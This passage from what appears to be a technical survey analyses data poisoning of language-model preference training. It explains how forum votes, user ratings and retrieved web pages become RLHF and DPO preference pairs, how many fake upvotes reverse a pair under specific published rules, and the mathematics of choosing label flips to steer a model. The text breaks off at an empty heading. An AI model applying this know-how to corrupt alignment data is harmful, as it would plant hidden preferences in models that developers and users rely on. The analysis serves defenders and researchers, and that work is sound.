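# Poisoning alignment training through the corpora used to construct preference examples

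## How preference training works and what it means to poison it

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it using comparisons between answers. People or other models look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. Developers use this method for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as how cautious or blunt an assistant should be. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Paid labellers produce some of the comparisons used in preference training, but others derive from user ratings, forum votes and web pages, and outsiders can contribute to all of these. Whether outsiders can use that access to change what a model favours depends a good deal on how the training works.

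### From predicting text to preferring answers

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of documents to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base model the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the name and then continues into unrelated web text. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

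The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token method as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes the training method that most later work adapted. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate but no information about which answers to avoid.

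A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced several times as many pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because honest labels conflict in more than a quarter of cases, a single false label doesn't stand out. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, since "chosen" records only which was better.

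The next step turns the pairs into a number that training can push upwards. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a score, and in practice it is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

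Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ given that prompt. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e \approx 2.718$, turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

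Suppose a user asks which web browser to install. Answer A compares several browsers, and answer B recommends one brand without giving reasons. If a half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A as $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0} + e^{1.0}) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73%.

Training compares that prediction with the label. The loss, or penalty, for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and log the natural logarithm. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the label is swapped so that B counts as chosen, the loss rises to 1.31 and training narrows the gap instead. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome the label contradicts, which is 0.27 for the true label and 0.73 for the false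 one. So a false label on a pair that the reward model already orders correctly moves the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as a true one, at least at first. With many labels on the same two answers, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of labels favouring A. If 73 judges in 100 favour A, the gap is about 1.0, and an attacker who swaps 23 of those 73 labels brings it to zero.

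### The KL penalty, and doing without a reward model

With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, it seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

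$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model writes, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. The second term is the KL penalty. The starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized.

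Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers somewhat like those it was trained on. If training pushes the language model too far from such answers, it learns to produce ones that score well without being better. Lambert mentions long, confident replies that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

The KL penalty is sometimes taken for a safeguard against poisoning as well, and the mathematics gives only partial support to that. The best model under this objective has a known form:

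$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. In the browser example, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, or 7.4. If poisoned labels had reversed the two scores, the odds would fall by the same factor. The penalty limits movement towards a false score exactly as much as movement towards a true one. What it does hold back is an answer that the starting model almost never writes, since even a large factor leaves a tiny probability small.

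Poisoned preference pairs can also affect training on prompts that no labeller saw. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score the outputs. The reward model applies whatever it learned from its preference pairs, including errors, to these prompts.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into Bradley-Terry. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

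$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_c) - \beta \log q(y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ again means an average, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable internal numbers $\theta$. The other symbols keep their meanings. The ratio $q(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls only to 0.63, so the pressure to move the probabilities further apart remains strong. Swapping the label exchanges $y_c$ and $y_r$, so the same procedure makes the worse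 answer more likely.

DPO is less predictable in practice than its formula suggests. Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, the rejected one by more, and it is unclear where the freed probability goes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) states that tampering with preferences affects the final model less directly and less predictably than tampering directly with numerical rewards.

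Preference training is now one of several methods developers use after pretraining. By late 2026 they also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, for mathematics and code, and on merging the skills of specialist models into one. An attacker who corrupts preference pairs therefore reaches only part of the process, but that part deals with tone, judgement and other things no program can check.

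Whether that counts as shaping a model's "values" depends on what the word means. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats the reward model as the place where values enter the system, but does not claim that it accurately represents human values. Ouyang and colleagues similarly claim only that their model is aligned to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers. In a minimal but usable sense, a model's values are the kinds of answer it favours across the prompts that ordinary users send.

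### Poisons, triggers and how researchers count them

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The simplest way to modify a preference pair is to flip its label, which changes which answer is marked as better but leaves the text unchanged. Careless labellers also flip labels by accident. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks from these accidents because an attacker can pick the pairs where a flip does the most damage, while accidental flips occur at random.

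Many published attacks aim to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is in the prompt. In NIST's scheme, a backdoor is the only attack that requires control over both the training data and the input when the model is in use, because someone has to type the trigger. This suits an attacker who wants a private way past a model's refusals, but it doesn't affect users who never type the trigger.

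An untriggered change is meant to affect every prompt of a given sort, without the attacker altering the prompts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its framework as an "identity trigger". For example, poisoned pairs might make a model recommend one browser to everybody who asks about browsers. This alters what the model values, in the sense above, whereas a backdoor leaves those values in place and adds an exception. The distinction is less clear when the trigger is something people say all the time, such as a politician's name. The useful test is whether ordinary users set off the behaviour without the attacker's help.

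This distinction affects how to interpret the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers define the wanted behavior separately for each study. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the prompts with a trigger on which the model gives a harmful answer, and separately checks that the model behaves safely on prompts without one. Unchanged behavior on clean prompts is a sign of success for a backdoor, but would be a complete failure for an attacker trying to shift the model's values. Measuring an untriggered attack also requires a baseline. If a clean model recommends the attacker's browser to 20% of users and the poisoned one to 35%, the attack has raised the rate by 15 percentage points.

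Poison ratio, the share of a dataset that is poisoned, is also easy to misread, because "the dataset" can mean several things. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request, and they state their fine-tuning poison ratio as a share of the refusals. A ratio of 2% is therefore 90 examples, or under 0.4% of all the fine-tuning examples. Both percentages are correct, but a comparison between studies that mixes them can be wrong by a factor of five.

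### Four levels of access

What an attacker can touch varies even more than what researchers measure. Four levels cover the cases that matter for preference training.

| Level of access | What the attacker controls | What other people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the preference dataset | Prompts, both answers and the labels | Filtering of the finished dataset, and the training itself |
| Relabelling its pairs | Which existing answer counts as chosen | The prompts and the wording of every answer |
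| Rating a model's answers | Their own prompts, and their ratings of the replies | What the replies contain, and whether ratings become training data |
| Writing only to a source corpus | Some posts, votes or web pages | Whether anyone collects them, how they become pairs, and on which side |

Editing is the strongest position, and it is open to anyone who publishes a dataset that others download, or to a dishonest supplier. A corrupt labeller can relabel answers. In a team of 40 that shares the work equally, one person labels 2.5% of them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes relabelling as more constrained than the usual position in poisoning research, where attackers add their own material. The term "label-flipping" can mislead, because Sanderson and colleagues use it for attacks that also insert a trigger phrase into the prompts, which requires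 editing access.

Any user of a product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can rate its responses. The clicks go into a database of user ratings. Whether developers train on this data or only use it to compare models depends on the application, according to Lambert. Developers can also cap what one account contributes. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user, or 0.6% of the 33,000 used to train their reward model. Users supplied only prompts, and contractors ranked the responses.

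Poisoning the last level, the source corpus, requires the least from the attacker. A source corpus is any collection of text, votes or ratings used to build preference pairs. For example, a developer might turn forum scores into labels, or have a model search the web while it writes or judges an answer. In the second case, the collection being searched is called a retrieval corpus. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists web scraping and open datasets among the places where poison can enter.

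These levels are not strict subsets of the first. Someone who posts on a forum can write the exact text of a future answer, which neither a rater nor a relabeller can do. From the top of the table to the bottom, other people make more decisions between the attacker's act and the finished pair. The attacker also tends to know less. Fendley and colleagues observe that many poisoning papers assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure, but a stranger with a forum account usually does not.

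The central question is whether results obtained with strong access carry over to weak access. One reason to think they do is that the loss formulas contain only the prompt and the two answers, so a poisoned pair has the same effect on training whoever put it there. An experiment with editing access therefore measures what such pairs do once they are in the dataset.

It is doubtful whether an attacker can get planted content into the preference data in a form that trains the model towards it. If an attacker plants 10,000 posts, the developer samples 5% of the forum, and a filter removes half of the planted posts in the sample, 250 remain. If half of those end up on the chosen side and half on the rejected side, 125 pairs train the model towards the planted content and 125 train it away. These numbers are made up, but each step exists in some form in real pipelines, and an attacker at the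 bottom of the table controls none of them directly. An experimenter who edits the dataset skips all of these steps.

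## How public text, votes and retrieved documents become preference pairs

Several developers have published their rules for turning forum votes, user ratings and web pages into preference pairs. These rules largely determine what an outsider can control. In some pipelines, an outsider's votes decide which of two existing answers counts as better. In others, material from web pages always goes into the chosen answer, without a vote.

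### Forum votes as labels

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, but question-and-answer sites already hold millions of answers that readers have voted on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) used such votes for an extra training stage. They trained a reward model first on millions of public pairs, then on a much smaller set, usually thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, that matched the desired behaviour. Even with only 500 pairs in the smaller set, training on the public pairs first clearly improved models above about a billion parameters.

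The largest share, 5.8 million training pairs, came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Each answer got a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. The researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit, where they compared the upvotes of two comments in the same discussion. They used only about 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they considered good, which shuts out an attacker who sets up their own forum.

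Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs. Askell and colleagues found edits whose comments said they reverted suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored text as better than the text it replaced. Ordinary vandalism, once reverted, therefore becomes the rejected text, and the model is trained away from it. To get planted text labelled as better, an outsider would have to replace good text with it and describe the edit as reverting vandalism. Other editors can undo such an edit.

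Before training, the researchers turned each pair of answers in this pipeline into two comparisons. The model had to prefer the better answer tagged "good" over the same answer tagged "bad", and the worse answer tagged "bad" over the same answer tagged "good". If the vote counts put the two answers in the wrong order, both comparisons are false.

Votes also depend on timing, because early comments get more readers. To account for this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) includes a pair only if the preferred comment was posted later and still has the higher score, according to Stanford's 2023 documentation. (One line of the documentation reverses the order, but the explanation and the data fields match the version given here.) The dataset contains 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits. Each post must have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. Comments by moderators,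 deleted accounts and the person who asked the question are excluded. The search for posts started from the 1,000 most popular in each subreddit, so a planted comment in an obscure thread would probably never enter the dataset.

Stanford also warns that Reddit scores are public and that a high score attracts more upvotes. An attacker who casts the first few upvotes may therefore draw more from honest readers. The successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has between one and ten million rows and includes data from Stack Exchange as well as Reddit.

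### WorldPM and the price of a label

Alibaba's Qwen team built the largest of these pipelines, which also has the clearest link to a major developer's own training. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Their rule for making pairs is simpler than Anthropic's. They subtract each answer's downvotes from its upvotes and add one if the asker accepted it. They then draw two answers to the same question with different totals and label the one with the higher total as chosen.

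Suppose answer A has a score of +3 and answer B has +2, so A is chosen. One upvote for B ties the scores, so the pair drops out of the dataset. A second upvote takes B to +4, and B becomes the chosen answer. The two votes cause a label flip, since the text of both answers is unchanged.

An outsider who can also post has more control. Most Stack Exchange questions in the dataset have only one reply, so they yield no pair. Adding a second reply and getting one vote for either creates a pair. An outsider can also satisfy the rule without any votes by posting a question, writing two answers from other accounts and accepting one of them, provided moderators leave the posts up. That person has then written the prompt and both answers and chosen the label.

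Requiring a minimum gap between vote totals would make it harder to reverse pairs with fake votes. To test whether close votes make poor training data, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by gap (1–2 votes, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more) and trained a model on each group. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the model trained on the closest pairs scored 79.9%, and the others scored between 84% and 86%. On the other four benchmarks it did about as well as the others, and on two of them it did best. The researchers concluded that the gap doesn't matter much, and they give no minimum. That is reasonable for data quality if the votes are honest, but it keeps the pairs that can be reversed with the fewest fake votes.

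*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) used a mild version of such a minimum, keeping a Stack Exchange post only if at least one of its answers had 30% more upvotes than another. Applying each published rule to the same example shows how much the details matter. Answer A again starts at +3 and answer B at +2, nobody has accepted either, and the attacker only adds upvotes to B.

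| Pipeline | What makes an answer the chosen one | Upvotes B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Higher net votes | 2 |
| Rosset and colleagues | More upvotes, in a post with at least one 30% gap | 2 |
| Askell and colleagues | Higher rounded logarithm of upvotes | 3 |
| Stanford (SHP) | Higher score and posted later | 2 if B came later, otherwise no number is enough |

The rounding in Anthropic's rule makes +2, +3 and +4 tie, so B has to reach +5 to rank above A. Two downvotes on A would also put B ahead, since they would drop A to +1, which falls into a lower bracket. SHP's timing rule is stricter because votes can never make the earlier comment the preferred one. Stanford also suggests training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, in which case a later B would need five upvotes.

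Reversing 1% of WorldPM's 15 million pairs would take 300,000 votes at two votes per pair, and many pairs would need more because their vote gaps are wider than the one in the example. An attacker targeting one product or programming library would need far fewer votes to dominate the pairs on that subject, though such a narrow preference might not survive the later stages of training.

### Why Qwen chose Stack Exchange, and why it kept the noise

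To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. On RewardBench the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%, and Stack Exchange also came first on the other four benchmarks. A model trained only on the mathematics board did nearly as well on RewardBench, at 83.3%, so votes on mathematics answers affect how a reward model scores ordinary conversation. This is evidence that broad qualities of a good answer carry over between subjects, but we can't conclude from it whether a planted preference for one brand or opinion would too.

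The team also tried to clean the data by running an existing reward model over the pairs and removing those in which it scored the rejected answer higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They then trained models only on the removed Stack Exchange pairs. Those models picked the better answer on RewardBench between 16% and 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The removed pairs had therefore taught a consistent preference, mostly opposite to the benchmark's.

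Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against this kind of filter. They say it teaches the new model the old model's preferences, and that votes contradicting a reward model may reflect real differences in what people prefer rather than noise. The argument has some merit, but a developer who accepts it gives up a step that might have caught reversed labels, because labels flipped by an attacker would also disagree with the existing model.

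What came out of the forum stage then went into Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM further on "in-house preference data" and used it as the reward model for reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, one of the company's language models. A second run used a reward model without the forum stage. The forum stage improved all five in-house scores:

| In-house test | Without forum stage | With forum stage | Gain in points |
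|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.3 |
| Code | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.9 |
| Open question answering | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.1 |
| Creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.6 |
| Following instructions | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 4% to 8%, but only three of the five fall in that range. The comparison is still good evidence that public votes can change a model at the end of a company's RLHF process, after a further round of training on other preference data.

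WorldPM provides weaker evidence that forum pairs shape what a model values. As the number of pairs grew, WorldPM got steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, but it showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference, where people or models pick the answer they like. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because larger WorldPM models were less influenced by length and formatting, while many of the judges in those tests still favored long answers.

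### Ratings from a public service

*Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) gives a small, clear example of how ratings of a system's own output become preference pairs. Lean Finder is a search engine for theorems in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Users of the public website can vote each search result up or down. For every query, the researchers paired each upvoted result with each downvoted one and trained the search model on the pairs with a version of DPO.

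This rule multiplies a user's influence. Someone who upvotes three results and downvotes four for one query creates 12 pairs with seven clicks, which would be about 1% of the dataset's 1,154 pairs. That total includes pairs from two other sources. In blind comparisons, users chose the better of two search engines, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then decided which individual results to mark as helpful or unhelpful. For questions collected from a public Lean discussion forum, GPT-4o judged the results alone.

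An outsider using Lean Finder writes the prompt and sets the label but cannot write the answers, which are formal statements from an existing collection. The researchers also kept training on their original, much larger dataset so that the ratings would not degrade the search engine's general performance. Although Lean Finder returns existing statements rather than free text, the same conversion from clicks to pairs would work just as well for a chatbot that shows several answers. The section on recommender systems covers models trained on ratings of Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X.

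### Web pages behind the chosen answer

Even without attackers, votes are a weak guide to the quality of AI-written text. Rosset and colleagues trained a reward model on Stack Exchange votes alone and tested it on pairs of AI-written answers to difficult research questions. It agreed with human judges 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Agreement rose to 67% after they added pairs that a language model had helped to write.

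Some of those added pairs draw on web search. The researchers sent a question to Microsoft's Bing, gave the passages it returned to ChatGPT, and asked for an answer that used them as evidence. They also had ChatGPT answer without the passages, and always labeled the answer with evidence as the chosen one. For another kind of pair, a language model merged the two most upvoted Stack Exchange answers to a question. The merged text was the chosen answer, and replies with fewer votes were the rejected ones. If an outsider's reply reaches the top two, the model therefore merges it into the chosen answer.

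Before training, Rosset and colleagues asked people to compare examples and dropped pairs if people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. This checks whether answers with evidence are usually better than answers without it, but it isn't designed to detect one false passage among thousands of good ones. The researchers did not go on to train a language model with the result.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RACE-Align*, did take that last step. They started with 5,000 questions from a public dataset on traditional Chinese medicine and built a preference pair from each:

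1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrites the question so that it sounds more like something a user would ask.
2. Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, answers it without search results. This becomes the rejected answer.
3. An AI search tool such as Grok DeepSearch gathers material from the web. A clean-up step removes stray markup and checks that the material is relevant and informative.
4. Gemini writes out a line of reasoning based on that material, and then a final answer that follows the reasoning. Together they become the chosen answer.
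5. DPO trains Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, to prefer the chosen answer and its reasoning.

The web material enters only at the third step and reaches only the chosen answers. Planted posts therefore would not be split evenly between chosen and rejected answers, so they would not partly cancel out as the arithmetic at the end of the previous section assumed. If a planted claim gets into the search results and Gemini repeats it, DPO trains the small model towards that claim.

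Outsiders can write a page and try to make it rank well, but they don't control whether the search tool fetches it or whether Gemini uses it. They don't choose the questions either, although in this case anyone could read them in advance because the dataset is public. A planted claim would also be only one of many differences between the two answers in a pair, which come from different models and differ in length, style and kind of reasoning. DPO responds to all of these differences at once.

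As Yan and colleagues describe it, the clean-up step checks for relevance and information density but not for whether a source is trustworthy. They do say that the method requires attention to the quality of search results, and their own evaluation supports this. Five volunteers with a background in Chinese medicine rated the small model's accuracy at 4.2 out of 5 before training and 3.8 after, while the rating for richness of information rose from 3.0 to 4.6. No attacker was involved. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and retrieved errors are only one candidate, but a model that becomes more detailed and less accurate is a bad sign for a method meant to add reliable knowledge.

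The finished training examples contain the question and the two answers. The retrieved material remains in an earlier version of the dataset, so someone with only the training file cannot see which web pages an answer came from.

### Judges that search before they decide

A web page can affect training even if none of its text appears in an answer. If a judge model searches the web before it scores or compares answers, the pages it reads influence its verdict, so a false page could lead it to rank a correct answer below an incorrect one.

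*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that uses retrieved web pages to reduce false statements. The method takes prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and fetches up to ten web pages for each through Google Search before training begins. It discards prompts with fewer than three reliable documents. During training, a verifier model compares each new answer with the stored pages and gives it one of two scores. With eight answers per prompt and up to four passes over the data, one stored page could affect as many as 32 scores. The page can keep affecting scores even after the website corrects it, because the verifier reads the saved copy.

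These scores feed directly into reinforcement learning, without first becoming preference pairs. A judge in *Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closer to producing such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search on, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. The researchers used it to check whether their training method had harmed the general quality of a model's answers (it picked the trained model 508 times and the original 491 times), and did not train on its verdicts. But a preference pair contains only a prompt, two answers and a winner, so a developer could save these verdicts and train on them without changing the judge.

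Wang and colleagues write that checks on factual accuracy increasingly rely on retrieval, which suggests that retrieval-based judges will matter more. These judges give an outsider narrower control than RACE-Align does. The outsider can influence what the judge treats as true, but the models being trained write both answers, so a planted page can only lead the judge to reward a falsehood that some model has already written.

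### What laboratories disclose

The Qwen paper describes its forum data in detail, including how it treated accepted answers, but says almost nothing about its other preference data. The "in-house preference data" that its reward model was trained on after the forum stage could have come from paid labellers, users, other models or some mixture. Anthropic's 2021 paper lists its sources and pairing rules, though Stanford notes that Anthropic did not release the Reddit pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper says that hired contractors ranked the answers.

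All three describe particular research projects. They show that two large developers have trained reward models on public votes, and that at least one of them tested the result in its own RLHF pipeline. Whether any product now on sale went through such a stage is still unknown, as are how much weight the votes had if it did and which accounts and posts a filter removed beforehand. Evidence for the other routes is similarly limited, because Lean Finder and RACE-Align are academic projects, and a company could run either method on a much larger scale or not at all.

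Many public votes remain unused. Wang and colleagues call their 15 million pairs modest by the standards of language model training, and suggest collecting more from other forums and social media.

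## Theory: how many corrupted comparisons an attacker needs

Two fake upvotes can reverse a single forum pair. It is harder to work out how many reversed pairs would change the trained model in a way the attacker wants, because all the pairs act on the same set of model weights. Three papers give answers for simplified models that can be solved exactly.

### What one flip does

Yang, Xu and Lai start from a simple fact about DPO, which they prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. It holds for log-linear policies, which resemble a language model with everything frozen except its last layer. A fixed function $\psi(x,y)$ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature. With the weights collected in a vector $\theta$, the probability of an answer is

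$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

The DPO loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the denominator cancels. If the starting model has weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, what remains for one pair is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\, d\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad d = \psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)$$

Here $d$ is the feature difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Training moves the weights against the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss. The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the pair's gradient is

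$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,d$$

Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which changes the sign of both $d$ and $z$:

$$\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{flip}} = \beta\,\sigma(z)\,d$$

Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives

$$\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{flip}}-\nabla\ell = \beta\,[\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)]\,d = \beta d$$

because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. The weights have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every point in training. The pulls of 0.27 and 0.73 in the first section's browser example add up to 1 for the same reason.

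### Choosing flips that add up

Yang and colleagues add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ to the total loss, which guarantees a single minimum. Training ends there, at the point where the gradient is zero. Suppose the attacker wants it to end at weights $\theta^\dagger$ instead. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. The attacker then needs a set of flips $F$ that cancels it:

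$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta d_i = -g^\dagger$$

Take three pairs about web browsers and two features, how detailed an answer is and how hard it pushes a certain brand.

| Pair | The chosen answer, compared with the rejected one | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More detailed, pushes the brand less | (1, −1) |
| 2 | Less detailed, pushes the brand less | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | More detailed, pushes the brand equally | (1, 0) |

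With $\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and starting weights of zero, clean training ends at weights of about (0.44, −1.06), which favor detail and disfavor the brand. The attacker wants (0.44, +1.06), which keeps the weight on detail and reverses the sign of the weight on the brand. At that target the clean gradient is (0, 2), so the flips must add up to (0, −2) to cancel it.

Flipping pair 1 alone gives (1, −1), and flipping pair 2 alone gives (−1, −1). Either flip moves the brand preference but also changes the preference for detail. Flipping both gives (0, −2), and this is the only combination that makes training end exactly at the target.

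Three labels allow only eight combinations, so an attacker can reach at most eight models. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ combinations, which is still finite, so an attacker with an exact target can usually only approximate it. Yang and colleagues prove that a small error in the sum puts the trained weights close to the target, as long as the loss has enough curvature.

### Finding the flips, or proving that none exist

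Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper offers two algorithms.

The lattice attack (BAL-A) looks for the combination of flips that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $M^2$ per flip. If $M$ is large enough, the best solution never uses the same pair twice, which a real attacker couldn't do. If an exact attack exists and $M$ is small enough, the best solution is an exact attack with the fewest possible flips. There may be no $M$ that satisfies both conditions. On a sample from Stanford's SHP dataset, the first guarantee required $M$ above 6.7 and the second required it below 1.3. Both guarantees also apply only to the true optimum, which the program's fast approximate search could miss.

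The greedy attack (BMP-A) repeatedly picks the pair whose flip lines up best with what remains to be cancelled. It provably finds the right flips if the flip vectors point in sufficiently different directions. Coherence measures this as the largest overlap between any two vectors, from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (two on the same line). In a random subset of 401 SHP pairs, coherence was 0.807, so the guarantee covers only one flip. In a subset chosen for low coherence, it covers two.

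In practice both algorithms do better than their guarantees. On 50 SHP pairs with seven planted flips, both found all seven, the greedy one in about a seventh of a millisecond. But the researchers chose the flips first and then defined the target as the result of those flips. The tests show that the algorithms can recover a solution known to exist, but not whether an attacker could reach a target they care about with few flips. The retrained model changed little when the lattice attack picked many of the wrong flips, so very different sets of flips can produce much the same model.

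The impossibility results are more useful to a defender, and the simplest is a minimum number of flips. The paper assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Because the loss is a sum over pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles $g^\dagger$ for a fixed target, so the minimum stays a roughly constant share of the dataset.

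Two sharper certificates rule out every attack with at most $K$ flips. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors, $\|V\|$ its spectral norm (the most it can stretch any vector), $B$ the length of the longest column, $\mu$ the coherence and $\varepsilon$ the miss the attacker will tolerate. No attack exists if either of these holds:

$$\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad (\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

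In the browser example, both certificates correctly rule out a single flip, while the minimum count does not. The second certificate may add little on real data. With a coherence of 0.807, it limits the combined push of 1,000 flips to $898B$, but simple addition already limits it to $1{,}000B$. Each certificate applies to one target at a time, so a developer has to decide which outcomes to check.

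### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

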